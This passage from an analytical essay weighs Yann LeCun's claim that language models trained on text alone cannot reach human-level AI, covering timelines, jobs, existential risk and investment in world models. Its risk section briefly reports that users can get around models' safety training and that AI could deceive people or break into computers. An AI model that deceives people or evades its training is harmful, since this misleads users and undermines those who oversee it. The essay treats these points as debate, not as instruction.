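Developers' use of images in training seems to support LeCun, since they would hardly pay to process pictures if words were enough. Someone who thinks text is rich in information can reply that images mainly teach a model to handle images. When Wu and colleagues replaced the pictures in their training data with blanks, the models predicted ordinary text almost as well.

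Reinforcement learning has improved models' reasoning, mostly on problems where a program can check the answers. LeCun's supporters can say that copying human writing was evidently not enough to produce good reasoning. Their opponents can reply that the models improved without any video, since the problems, the attempts and the checks were all symbols.

LeCun had expected feedback to be a bottleneck. In May 2023, according to Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, he said that paying "a few thousand people in Kenya or India" to rate answers could never cover all human knowledge, and that it would take millions of volunteers, vetted the way Wikipedia's are. He may be right about questions that only a person can judge. For code and mathematics, developers got around this by having a computer run the tests or check the proof.

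Synthetic data is text that models write to train other models. Developers' demand for it suggests that good human text is scarce. Synthetic data can't contain new observations. If a model's training data doesn't include how hard one must bend a carrot to snap it, generating text about carrots won't add that information. But synthetic data can include the steps that a textbook skipped, which makes what was already implicit in text easier to learn.

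Tool use is the hardest addition to count as evidence for either side. A model that can run programs receives the results of its own actions, which is close to the interaction LeCun says language models lack, and he has accepted that a simulated world could provide grounding. But the model usually sends commands and receives results as text, and a computer, though a real environment, is much more orderly than a physical one such as a kitchen.

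LeCun's 2023 forecast isn't much of a test, because its score depends on whether additions such as a chain of thought count as a new design, and his own remarks don't settle that. According to the Northeastern notes, the word "auto-regressive" was the key to his criticism, and "a planner on top of LLMs, or a chain of thought" could solve the problem. At Davos he spoke of attempts to "bolt some warts on them" and said the job would have to be done differently. If a chain of thought counts as a new design, the forecast has partly come true, because the leading systems no longer answer hard questions by writing the first thing that comes. If it counts as a wart, the forecast is doing badly, because people now use autoregressive models for far more than they did in 2023.

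### From bytes to timelines

LeCun has used the calculation about the four-year-old to argue that human-level AI is a long way off. In the TIME interview, he gave the version in which the child gets 50 times as much data as the model. The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, objected that text encodes the whole history of human knowledge, whereas a child's eyes deliver only basic facts about a three-dimensional world. LeCun answered with the thinness argument and concluded that human-level AI was "not just around the corner".

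LeCun argued the same way at Davos, using the newer figures. He said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, then added, "We're not going to get that level of AI within two years". That period ends in January 2027. No machine will be able to do everything a ten-year-old can by then, so on his reading he will have been right.

But the calculation can't support a date. At most it shows that text alone isn't enough, and the delay then depends on how long it takes to add what is missing. LeCun's own estimates of that have not been especially long. At Davos he hoped to have systems of "a complete different paradigm", perhaps with some common sense, within three to five years. He was more cautious in April 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that within five years researchers might at best be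 convinced that they were "on a good path towards human intelligence". His reason was that AI had always turned out to be harder than people thought, a sensible historical argument that doesn't rely on the calculation.

Others who know the field well expect human-level AI sooner. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that January that speakers, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, clearly disagreed about how close current models were to human intelligence. Some of this disagreement is about which abilities to count. Someone who cares about research and office work can think human-level AI is near and still accept LeCun's point about dinner tables.

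The same difference affects forecasts about jobs. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun calls the idea that AI will erase 20 percent of jobs "ridiculously stupid", partly because new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver the productivity they promised. Productivity gains could be that slow even if text contained all the information a machine needed. Many people also work entirely with words and code, and a model could affect their jobs without understanding falling cups.

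### From limits to risk

LeCun called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterous" at Northeastern in 2023 and again in the TIME interview. His main argument in TIME is about motives and doesn't use the calculation. He says intelligent beings don't necessarily want to dominate. In his account, people have that drive because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, and orangutans lack it because they are not social. He argues that developers would set an AI system's goals and have no reason to include domination, and that if someone built a bad system anyway, better ones would defeat it.

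Perrigo pressed LeCun on each step. He pointed out that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power, and asked what would happen if one of them gave an AI that goal. When LeCun compared good AI systems to the police and the army, Perrigo replied that those have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were freely available. Neither objection depends on what a machine can learn from text.

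LeCun cites the limits of language models when he discusses the risks of current systems. At Davos he said that these systems were "intrinsically unsafe", because developers can only train them to behave and users can get around the training, but that this was "not particularly dangerous because they're not particularly smart either". He also said that governments had been "brainwashed" about existential risk into passing rules that harm open-source AI. In TIME he cited a RAND Corporation report that found that the systems of the day didn't make it easier to plan a biological attack. He said this was because they "can't invent new things" and only repeat public data.

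That explanation has become less convincing. AI systems have since found mathematical results that were not in their training data, so people can no longer assume that a model is harmless because it only repeats what it has read. LeCun did say that future systems would be "a different story". But if, as he said at Davos, language models are hard to control and safe mainly because they are limited, then the difficulty of controlling them becomes more worrying as they become more capable.

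Perrigo added a simpler reply in his newsletter. Though agnostic about existential risk, he wrote that "AIs don't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous", since a stupid one can do enough harm if somebody deploys it badly. One could add that breaking into a computer or deceiving a person takes no knowledge of how cups fall, and text is full of examples of both. A gap in a model's physical knowledge is therefore reassuring only about harms that require that knowledge.

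### Why people still make the argument

LeCun was still repeating the calculation on stage in Paris in July 2026, and his conclusion has kept appearing since. In September, 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* introduced his talk at a computer vision conference with the line that AI will never get into the physical world on language and tokens alone. The Seoul speech followed in October.

The argument was still news on 30 November, when IT之家 reported on the clip, but LeCun may not have just repeated it. IT之家 called the interview recent but gave no date. The figures match those from Davos in January 2025, so the recording may be nearly two years old.

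The argument persists partly because hardly anyone tests the strict claim about language alone. The leading developers have no commercial reason to train their best model only on text. Critics can credit the images when a model that has also seen them correctly answers a question about a pushed table, and defenders of text can blame the training when it fails.

"Human-level" is also open to interpretation. LeCun dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because, as he said in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, "human intelligence is actually quite specialized". He told TIME that machines would have to reach the level of a cat before that of a person. On this scale, a system that proves famous theorems but can't load a dishwasher is still below a cat. That is a legitimate way to use "human-level", and a roboticist would probably prefer it. But if people are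 specialised too, a machine could be far better than them at some tasks and far worse at others, and there may be no single human level for it to reach.

The failures LeCun points to are also real and easy to see. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that in Paris he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video from industrial sensors. That is too strong for models that take images, but fair for text-only models. Anyone who expects good public text to get scarcer also has a practical reason to want models that learn from video, whatever they think of the comparison with a child.

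Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind raises a related worry about science in a paper mentioned by IT之家. He argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius and should be able to run simulations that include a body, so that they can build physical intuition before they derive a formula or write code. The new proofs suggest that mathematics doesn't require such intuition, though physics might.

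The calculation is probably popular partly because it is easy to repeat. It takes about a minute, uses only multiplication, and ends with the result that a toddler has taken in more data than a language model. Few listeners are likely to ask why a byte from the optic nerve should be worth as much as a byte of text. The argument may also have lasted because a prediction that something will "never" happen has no date by which it can be declared wrong.

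### The money on each side

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Quartz reports that the company states on its website that real intelligence "does not start in language. It starts in the world".

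Other companies are also investing in world models. World Labs sells Marble, which generates explorable three-dimensional environments. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates virtual worlds in which AI agents can practise, and Elon Musk's xAI has hired staff from Nvidia to build world models for video games. Louis Castricato left a doctorate on language models at Brown to found Overworld, which also makes game worlds. He told the Associated Press that fundamental research on language models was basically over and "now it's just applications". Many of these products are closer to what World Labs calls "renderers" than to the planning systems LeCun has in mind, so not all of their funding counts as support for his programme.

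All this is small next to the spending on language models. Quartz calls world models "a side bet", and the Associated Press reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. LeCun told his audience at Brown that the industry had invested "literally hundreds of billions" on the assumption, which he called "complete BS", that language models would reach human-level intelligence. Even if that means only $200 billion, AMI's round is half a percent of it. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI division, which includes xAI, had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Losses at that rate would use up AMI's billion dollars in about 37 days.

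The funding imbalance doesn't show who is right. Investors fund products that will sell soon. Chatbots already sell, whereas LeCun expects the first uses of his world models to be in controlling factories and engines. Some companies also have a stake in both approaches. Nvidia invested in AMI and sells chips to the companies LeCun criticises, and Google builds both language models and virtual worlds.

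Almost everyone prominent in the dispute now stands to gain from winning it. LeCun told CNBC in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise prices or cut costs, "or there's going to be a big bubble explosion". His company, AMI, competes with both for investors and staff, and he has suggested Meta as its first customer. Developers of language models can raise more money if investors believe those models will reach human level. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had a valuation of $32 billion in July 2026, about nine times AMI's, and had not released a product.

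These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they probably don't explain where LeCun's belief came from. In 2016 he was already recommending that machines learn from video, and he kept calling language models a dead end while his employer, Meta, was spending heavily on them.
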